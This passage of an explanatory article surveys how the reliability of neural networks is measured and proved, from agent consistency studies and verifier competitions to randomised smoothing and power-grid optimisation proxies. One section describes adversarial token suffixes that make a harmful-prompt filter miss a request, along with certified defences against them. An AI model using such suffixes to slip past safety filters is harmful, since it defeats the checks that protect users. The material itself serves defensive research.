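They conclude that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability, which their overall score measures by combining consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Scores also differ between types of task. Princeton's *Agent* results page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

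The study doesn't separate the causes of variation. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so differences between runs of those models come from rounding and from changes in the environment, such as changes to web pages. They left the reasoning models at their default settings, where random sampling may add to the variation.

### How far the internal state can move

Anyone who can run a model can measure its consistency and how much its outputs vary across paraphrases. Someone with access to the weights can also examine how stable its next-token prediction is. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this stability, the token constraint bound.

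A language model's last layer summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, wᵢ, and its score is the dot product wᵢ · h. A small change to the prompt moves h, which changes the scores and therefore the list of next-token probabilities, o. Liu and colleagues calculate how far h can move before o changes by more than a chosen amount ε, measured as the length of the difference between the old and new lists.

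They start from the rate at which each probability changes with each number in h. The overall size of these rates, multiplied by the distance h moves, limits the change in o, provided the movement is small. Dividing ε by the size of the rates gives

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²),

where the sum runs over all tokens, oᵢ is the probability of token i, and μ is the average of the tokens' lists weighted by their probabilities. The bound δ is very large when one token has nearly all the probability. It is smaller when several tokens with very different lists are all likely.

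The leading token can change well within δ, which Liu and colleagues describe as its safety margin. Suppose the scores are again 2.00 and 1.99, ignore all other tokens, and let d be the distance between the two tokens' lists. The formula gives δ ≈ 2.83 × ε/d, which is 0.28/d for ε = 0.1. Moving h by 0.01/d in the worst direction makes the scores equal, and any further movement puts the second token ahead. The lead can therefore change at about one twenty-eighth of δ, because the probabilities hardly move when it does. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, although two distributions can never differ by more than about 1.41. Their analysis focuses on comparing δ across cases, such as different prompts, which is a more defensible use.

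In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether it is correct that 9.11 is numerically greater than 9.9. It gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 98%, and δ was 4.47. When asked "Would you say 9.11 is significantly greater than 9.9?", it gave "Yes" a probability of 73%, and δ was 1.09. The less stable answer, with the lower δ, was wrong here, but stable answers can also be wrong. On a school mathematics problem, adding the clarification "7 days" raised δ from 8.2 to 47.0 but reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%. Another version of the prompt had a δ of about 49,450 and also produced no correct answers.

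The bound may still help in choosing prompts. When Liu and colleagues selected prompts for a high δ as well as for accuracy, worst-case accuracy under small changes was 65%, compared with 40% when they chose the prompts that made the right answer most probable. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 70%. Most of these experiments used one fairly small model.

The bound covers only the last step of the computation for a single token. It doesn't determine how far a given change to the prompt will move h, which depends on all the earlier layers. A proof that an output is stable under a set of input changes has to follow those changes through the whole network.

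### Repeating an output and predicting one

With Thinking Machines' changes, a model run on the same hardware and software will give the same response to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" as it did the last 1,000 times. This doesn't help anyone predict the response to "Tell me about Richard Feynman's politics" if nobody has run that prompt. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file into a short code, are an extreme example of a process that is repeatable but hard to predict. The same file always gives the same code, but if a single letter changes, nobody can tell what the new code will be without computing it.

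Determinism makes testing easier, because an engineer can reproduce a failure exactly and needs only one run to see what the system does with a given prompt. But it does not reduce the number of different prompts that need testing.

An airline's model can word its sampled replies differently and still give the correct refund in all of them. A deterministic model might instead give the wrong refund whenever a customer uses a particular phrase. It would repeat the mistake each time it received the same request, and an airline that didn't know the phrase couldn't predict which customers would get the wrong refund.

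## Proving a property for every input in a set

A proof can cover every number between 0 and 1, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many, if it tracks whole sets of inputs through a network instead of one input at a time. Researchers call a program that does this a verifier. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a property, a verifier proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer, usually because it has run out of time.

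### Ranges and lines

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. The property to prove, y ≤ 1, is true because y is the distance between the two inputs.

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for every quantity in turn. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because the separate ranges don't include the constraint that at most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above 0 at a time.

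Splitting the input set into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 for the whole set.

Linear relaxation proves the same bound without splitting, by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed a widely used version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. This gives

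y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the connection between h₁ and h₂. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. It then sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the worst value.

The line below a ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. With slope 1 for h₁ and slope 0 for h₂, the lower bound is y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which allows y to be −1. With equal slopes, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

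The sum x₂ + h₁ equals the larger of the two inputs, so it is at most 1, but only splitting gives this exact bound. Intervals give 2, and the lines give 1.5, because their upper bound on the sum, (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

### Exact methods and their cost

A verifier can also describe a ReLU exactly. For z between −1 and 1, it introduces a switch a that is either 0 or 1 and requires

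h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

With a = 1, these conditions force h to equal z, and with a = 0 they force h to be 0. The whole network then becomes a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and a commercial solver can search for the largest possible y. Venzke and colleagues used this encoding for their power-station networks. If a can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the largest h the conditions allow is (z + 1)/2, the line from the relaxation.

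Most leading verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting in a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole input set. If this bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and computes a new bound for each. It drops every case it has proved and splits the others again. For networks with few inputs, splitting the range of an input can work better. The verifier usually also searches for counterexamples, because a single one disproves the property.

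With 30 undecided ReLUs, there can be about a billion cases, so the order in which a verifier splits them matters. It can try several splits and compare the resulting bounds before choosing one. Davis et al. (2026) added this kind of lookahead to two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and report consistent speedups. The trial splits also yielded extra facts that shortened the rest of the search.

No known refinement removes the exponential worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built this way. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming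 three conditions of which at least one must hold.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron can compute max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two neurons per variable can detect values that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that finds inputs for which no clause fails and every value is 0 or 1 has solved the puzzle. Since the network has only one neuron per clause and two per variable, a method that could verify every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

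Practical problems can be much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One of the ten properties they tested is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 of these problems in less than two minutes each.

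### What verifiers can prove today

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all entries on rented computers of equal cost. Its problems are grouped into benchmarks, and a benchmark counts towards the main ranking if at least half of the participants vote for it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 regular problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

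In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 verifiers on 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress. The 94% rate also doesn't predict success on an arbitrary network, because nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

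The difficulty depends on the size of the network, the number of inputs that can vary and how far they can vary. These are the best results on six of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
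| Collins RUL | Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| CORA | Classify small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| cGAN | Generate road images and estimate distances | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The cGAN networks are the largest in the table, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. The CIFAR-100 result understates what verifiers can do, because the benchmark's organisers removed the cases that a basic version of CROWN could prove.

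In the competition, problems with large networks usually have small input sets. The largest network, a photograph classifier, has 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. In another benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The cersyve problems cover every state of a controlled system within fixed limits, but their networks have at most 4,000 parameters.

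Language models are much larger. The Qwen3 model in Thinking Machines' experiment has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Kaulen contributed six such image classifiers to the 2026 competition. Ordinary networks reach more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. One of Kaulen's networks is 83.5% accurate, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of the test images that its answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a similar network is 57.2% accurate and provably correct on 35.5% of the images. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 such problems were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

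### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is software and can contain bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. An early version of another entry, Agate, had 955 such errors, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

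Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find, so it can reveal when a verifier wrongly claims a proof. Another entry, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if extensive sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not proofs. It received penalties on two of the 21 problems in the cGAN benchmark.

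A subtler difficulty is that many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds its numbers. A proof that holds by a comfortable margin is therefore safer than one that only just succeeds. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. Since 2026, counterexamples must satisfy the input limits exactly and are run in one fixed software environment, but Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to the limit may still depend on details of the arithmetic.

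Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition. Its developers used Claude Code, an AI system, to build most of it over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Nobody would need to trust its code if it produced a certificate, a proof that a small independent program can check. The organisers hope to require such certificates eventually.

### What attention adds

Language models use transformers, whose attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

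If the input can vary, both the query and the key are uncertain, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. If both equal some x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval bounds treat the factors as unrelated and allow −1. Planes can bound a product as lines bound a ReLU, but the bounds are loose. For q and k between −1 and 1, the standard planes give q × k ≤ 1 + k − q and q × k ≤ 1 + q − k. When q and k are both 0, each of these allows a product as high as 1, although the true product is 0.

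Softmax introduces exponentials and a division. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and their scores can each vary between −1 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 10. Bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for each weight, and therefore a range of 2.4 to 17.6 for the output. The next layer starts from this range, so the errors can grow from layer to layer. Layer normalisation adds further error because it divides by a measure of how spread out the numbers are, and that measure is also uncertain.

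Shi, Zhang and colleagues derived linear bounds for attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They applied the bounds to transformers with up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. For a given review, they computed how far the numbers that represent one or two of its words can move while the bounds still guarantee the same classification.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bounds with a method called DeepT. It represents sets of inputs by shapes called zonotopes, which record how different quantities depend on the same sources of uncertainty. DeepT certified changes that were on average 28 times as large as the earlier bounds could handle. It could also prove that a verdict stays the same when every word may be replaced by any of its listed synonyms, even when there were too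 many combinations to try.

The competition has included transformers for several years, but they remain tiny. Its vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, has two networks with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The Qwen3 model has about three million times as many. The ViT networks have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier has to prove that a network's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by up to one step out of 255.

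Verifiers have had trouble with these networks. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that the solver behind Marabou could wrongly rule out counterexamples. The ViT benchmark is poorly suited to catching such mistakes because its designers removed most images with known counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), which works towards zonotope methods for large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks they describe involves a model that generates text.

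### Why text is harder than images

A range around each pixel value describes a meaningful set of pictures because an image can change gradually, but words can't. If each of 20 words has five possible synonyms, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A verifier can draw a box around the numbers that represent the synonyms, but the box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. A counterexample at one of those points isn't evidence that a real sentence would cause a failure.

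The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much the problem must be simplified before current methods can handle it. Its two tasks are to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and to recognise risky medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into lists of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around each group in 30-dimensional space. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

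Such a proof covers only the small classifier. It does not apply to a wording that Sentence-BERT places outside the box, even if a person would consider that wording a paraphrase. To guarantee the property for every acceptable paraphrase, an operator would also have to define "paraphrase" and prove that Sentence-BERT places each one inside some verified box.

A proof normally covers only one forward pass, so proving a property of a whole response takes many proofs. At temperature 0, a verifier might prove that the model generates the same first token for every prompt in the set. It could then append that token and try to prove the same about the next one, so a response of 100 tokens would take 100 proofs. If two tokens are possible at any step, the verifier has to follow both continuations. With random sampling, many tokens are almost always possible, and methods that search the possible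 responses usually start from one fixed prompt rather than a set of prompts.

A verifier also needs a formal property to prove. For a quality such as harmfulness, that property is defined by how a checker classifies the model's output. If the checker is itself a large network, the verifier has to bound the checker's output as well as the model's.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing the network's interior. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label. The certificate is a distance R such that no change to the image shorter than R can alter that label, where the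 length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Suppose the classifier labels a share p of all noisy copies "cat", and an attacker then shifts the image by a distance r. The noisy copies shift with it. The proof uses no information about the classifier except p, so it must cover the worst case, in which the classifier outputs "cat" only where the shifted copies are least likely to fall. For normally distributed noise, those places lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.

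Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The boundary must lie at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image for the "cat" side to contain a share p of the copies. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by r, so the share of "cat" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as r is smaller than

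R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.9, R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 is enough to turn a black pixel white. But an attacker who spreads that change evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values alters each value by less than 1/255.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software estimates a lower limit for it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%. If all the copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.99993 and the radius R is about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, R could be at most about 2.5σ. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, but the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee.

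More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an ordinary network of the same type gets about 76% of images right. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed version was 67% accurate, and for 49% of images its prediction was correct and certified up to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%. The network had about 25 million parameters, but the method would work in the same way for a much larger one because it uses only the network's predictions. However, the certificate applies to the vote, so a user who runs the network once, without noise, has no guarantee.

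### Smoothing for text

Text needs a different kind of noise, so *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. Its certificates cover any combination of substitutions from that list, and the method works with large pretrained classifiers such as BERT because it uses only their outputs.

RanMASK (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) hides words instead. Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy keeps only ten of them visible, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces any five words, about 58% of the copies have none of those five visible, so they stay the same. The attack can change the classifier's answer on at most the other 42%. If the classifier labeled more than 92% of the original copies "sports news", that answer keeps its majority whatever the five new words are.

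This method gives the classifier only a tenth of the text to work with. If each copy showed half the words, 97% of copies would contain at least one of the five replaced words, and no certificate would be possible. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in a news-classification dataset against any change to five words, and more than half of the short film reviews in another dataset against any change to two. The certificates don't cover inserted or deleted words.

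*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses erasing to protect a filter for harmful prompts. An attacker may append meaningless-looking tokens to a harmful request so that the filter misses it. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on every version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one version is exactly the original request, so the procedure catches every request that the filter would have caught without the added tokens. This guarantee holds with certainty and requires no random sampling.

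For d = 20, the procedure needs 21 calls to the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every combination, which takes 4,526 calls for three insertions in a prompt of 30 tokens. False alarms also increase. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, so the rate would probably be lower. A harmful request that the filter doesn't recognise in its original form still gets through.

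*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the chatbot itself. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, gets a response to each, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. The paper's experiments supported this assumption for the attacks tested, but an attacker could look for one that survives such changes.

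All these methods need a small number of possible answers to vote on. A thousand copies of a request for an essay would produce a thousand different essays, with no majority. The vote could instead be on a yes-or-no property of the essays, but if each has 500 tokens, generating them takes half a million forward passes for one prompt.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier processes a network as a long list of operations, without using any knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such knowledge could shorten a proof. They studied 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. In the main case, the input was four numbers from 0 to 63. They proved a lower bound on accuracy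 over all possible inputs, so the guarantee allowed some errors.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 20 numbers instead of four it would take about 10³⁶ runs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention layer in these models gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The proof therefore only needs to consider the largest number, the last number and one competitor, and to assume that the remaining positions hold worst-case values. That takes roughly 64³, or 262,144, cases.

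The researchers wrote 102 such proof strategies and compared the computation each needed with the accuracy it could guarantee. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds on accuracy. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter when the explanation behind the proof matched the model's workings more closely. They therefore suggest that the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound could measure how well someone understands a model.

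The main obstacle was what they call structureless noise. A trained weight matrix may follow a simple pattern closely but still have small, irregular deviations from it. Describing each deviation would make the proof long again, so a short proof only bounds their total size and assumes that they all push towards a wrong answer, although in reality they mostly cancel out. When a proof multiplies several such matrices, this worst-case bound can exceed the signal, and a large model multiplies far more matrices than these models did.

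Later studies extended the approach to other small networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed a transformer that adds numbers the way hours add on a clock. They looked for a bound on its ReLU layer that could be computed in time proportional to the number of parameters, and found that the layer approximates an integral by summing the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron.

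In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 pairs, few enough to check one by one. Their proof ran three times faster than that check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not prove any useful bound on accuracy using only the explanations that earlier researchers had published for such networks.

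## Constraint violations and distance from the optimum in models that make decisions

Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing the cheapest generation plan that respects a grid's limits. It is a good test of what can be proved about a model's decisions because the limits are equations, the cost is a number, and, for the simpler version of the problem, a conventional solver can find the best plan to compare with the model's. Researchers have therefore verified all three kinds of property for this problem: constraint satisfaction, distance from the best plan, and extra cost.

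### Why planners want a fast substitute

Suppose two power stations must together supply 150 MW for one hour, and each can produce up to 100 MW. The cheap station costs 10 per MWh and the expensive one 30. The best plan runs the cheap station at 100 MW and the expensive one at 50 MW, which costs 2,500. If the line from the cheap station can carry only 80 MW, the best plan runs that station at 80 MW and the expensive one at 70 MW, which costs 2,900.

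Real grids are harder because physical laws spread power over all the lines, so a change at one station alters the flows elsewhere. The full problem, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages and is nonlinear. Many researchers use a linear approximation, DC optimal power flow, for which a solver can find an exact solution.

A single DC problem doesn't take long to solve, but planners solve very many of them. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, simulated a study that covered each hour of one day under 10,000 scenarios. On a grid with 9,241 buses (connection points), a well-designed solver needed 711 seconds for these 240,000 problems, assuming that 24 processors shared the work perfectly. Two neural networks with 7.4 million parameters in total took 0.64 seconds.

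### Searching for the worst plan

Venzke and colleagues verified much smaller networks, with three layers of 50 ReLUs each. These networks take the demand at every bus and output the power of every generator except one. The remaining generator supplies whatever is missing, so the errors for all the others add up in its output. In 18 of 35 networks, this generator had the largest violation of a generator limit.

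Venzke and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to find the demand in the whole domain at which the network's plan exceeds a limit by the most. The result is exact if the solver finishes. If it stops early, it still gives an upper bound on the largest violation, and usually a lower bound from the worst case found so far.

One of their shortcuts weakens the guarantee. On average, 56.5% of the ReLUs stayed either on or off across all 100,000 sampled demand patterns, and the program fixes them in that state. The search could miss an unsampled demand pattern that would switch one of them, so the results are proofs only if no such pattern exists.

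Distance and extra cost are harder to verify because the program also needs to know the best plan for each demand it considers. Venzke and colleagues add the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which only a cheapest plan can satisfy. These conditions attach a price to power and a price to every limit. For the two stations, they come to the following:

- The plan is feasible.
- No limit has a negative price, and a limit that the plan doesn't reach has a price of 0.
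- For each running station, its cost plus the price of its upper limit equals the price of power.

The plan of 100 and 50 passes with a power price of 30 and a price of 20 on the cheap station's limit. The plan of 90 and 60 fails because neither station is at its limit, so both limits have a price of 0 and the price of power would have to be both 10 and 30.

The second condition requires that either the plan reaches the limit or the price is 0. The program needs a yes-or-no variable for each such choice, in addition to those for the ReLUs. On the 118-bus grid, the upper and lower limits of the lines and generators add about 410 such variables.

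This table compares the largest value in the 100,000 samples with the worst case the program found. Each figure is an average over five networks. The distance is the largest error in any generator's output, as a share of that generator's range. The extra cost is a share of the cost at full demand.

| Buses | Generator limit exceeded by: samples / worst case | Distance from best plan: samples / worst case | Extra cost: samples / worst case |
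|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 52 MW / 271 MW | 6.2% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 3.1% |
| 57 | 4 MW / 24 MW | 0.5% / 18.6% | 0.2% / 1.8% |
| 118 | 149 MW / 998 MW | 35.0% / 265.7% | 0.2% / 1.6% |
| 162 | 228 MW / 1,563 MW | unsolved | unsolved |
| 300 | 475 MW / 3,659 MW | unsolved | unsolved |

The worst case was usually less than ten times the largest value in the samples, but the ratio reached 38 for distance on the 57-bus grid. The programs for violations took an average of 1.4 minutes on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes of preparation. The two programs with KKT conditions took 26 minutes on the 118-bus grid, and the solver had not finished after three hours on the two largest grids.

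The extra cost is at most 1.6%, but the program does not require the network's plan to be feasible. On the same grid, a plan can exceed a generator's limit by 998 MW, almost a quarter of the maximum total demand.

### Using a network on less than it was trained for

Because the worst cases lie at the edge of the domain, Venzke and colleagues suggest training a network on a wider domain than it will be used on. They tested this by verifying their networks on load ranges narrower than the 60% to 100% used in training. For loads between 68% and 92%, every worst case on three grids fell to less than a fifth of its original size.

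This helps with the hours of highest demand only if the training domain extends beyond them. But above a certain demand, no plan satisfies all the limits, so there is no right answer to train on. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, look for the smallest change in demand that leaves a grid with no feasible plan.

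They bound the size of the smallest change in demand that makes the problem infeasible from above and below. Any change that makes the problem infeasible gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they construct a rule for how the generators respond to changes in demand, and calculate how large a change the rule can handle without breaking a limit. Smaller changes always leave at least one feasible plan, so this region could serve as the input domain for a proof. Finding a lower bound is difficult even on small grids. A commercial solver using a general-purpose method on a 14-bus grid found the right answer within an hour, but its proven lower bound was still 0.

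### Comparing with the best plan without describing it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, found a way to verify extra cost without the KKT conditions. Their program may compare the network's plan with any feasible plan:

largest value of C(network's plan) − C(other plan), over all demands in the domain and all feasible other plans.

To maximize the difference, the solver has to choose the cheapest other feasible plan. If the network proposes 90 and 60 for the two stations, the solver compares that plan with 100 and 50, because no other feasible plan gives a larger difference. The program therefore doesn't need prices or optimality conditions.

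The same shortcut doesn't work for distance. A program that maximises distance would find a feasible plan far from the network's, regardless of that plan's objective value. The result would still be a valid upper bound on the distance between the network's plan and the best plan, but usually a very loose one.

The networks in this study have final layers that keep each generator within its limits and match total generation to total demand. Their outputs can still overload lines, and the cost includes a penalty for each overload. On the 300-bus grid, the shorter program has 325 yes-or-no variables, compared with 861 for the KKT version. When total demand could vary by up to 5% and each load by another 5%, the shorter program took just under three hours to find the exact worst case, while the KKT version took almost five.

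Neither program finished within six hours with wider ranges on that grid, or with any range on a 1,354-bus grid. For the larger grid and a 20% range, the worst extra cost found was about $579,000, while the proven upper bound was $236 million, which is far too loose to help an operator decide whether to use the network.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a search that moves the demand step by step in the direction that increases the extra cost. On the 300-bus grid with a 1% range, it took seven seconds to find a case within 0.4% of the true worst case. With a 5% range, it got stuck at an extra cost of $572,000, below the true worst case of $651,000.

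Because the shorter program doesn't depend on KKT conditions, it also works for problems that involve yes-or-no decisions. Chen and colleagues tested it on the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The solver finished with 50 items when the values and the weight limit could vary by up to 10%, but with 80 items it finished only for variations of up to 5%.

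### Training with the worst case in view

All these proofs are done after training and cover the linear version of the problem. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses worst-case bounds during training, for networks that solve the full AC problem. Its grids have 57 to 793 buses, with loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

Two neural network designs show how the choice of output affects what can be proved. A power network outputs generator settings, and a conventional program then computes the resulting voltages and flows. Because that program works by repeated approximation, standard verifiers can't bound its results over a set of inputs. Giraud and colleagues could therefore verify only the generator limits for this design. A voltage network outputs the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the currents, flows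 and generator outputs, so a verifier can bound them all.

During training, the software uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the whole input domain. It adds the average of these bounds to the training loss. Power is the product of voltage and current, so the bounds on power are loose until the ranges of both are narrow. The software therefore penalises violations of voltage and current limits first and adds the penalties for generator power later.

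After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify the networks. This kind of verifier can only check whether the violation stays below a given value, so they repeatedly halved the range of possible values to find the lowest bound it could prove within 100 or 300 seconds. These are the results for the voltage networks, trained with and without the worst-case penalty, in per-unit values, where 0.35, for example, is 35% of the nominal voltage.

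| Buses | Generator power: without / with penalty | Line flow: without / with penalty | Voltage: without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 10.96 / 0.00 | 3.44 / 0.13 |
| 118 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 8.25 / 0.61 | 1.32 / 0.38 |
| 300 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 5.28 / 0.71 | 2.73 / 0.37 |
| 793 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 38.33 / 2.12 | 53.0 / 0.35 |

The reductions are large, but many of the figures without the penalty are loose upper bounds from searches that ran out of time. On the 793-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator's power limit in 5,000 test cases was 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it. The true worst case was therefore between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. Training with the penalty made the network much easier to bound, but it is uncertain whether it also improved the worst plans, because violations of the generator power limits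 in the test cases did not shrink on most of the grids.

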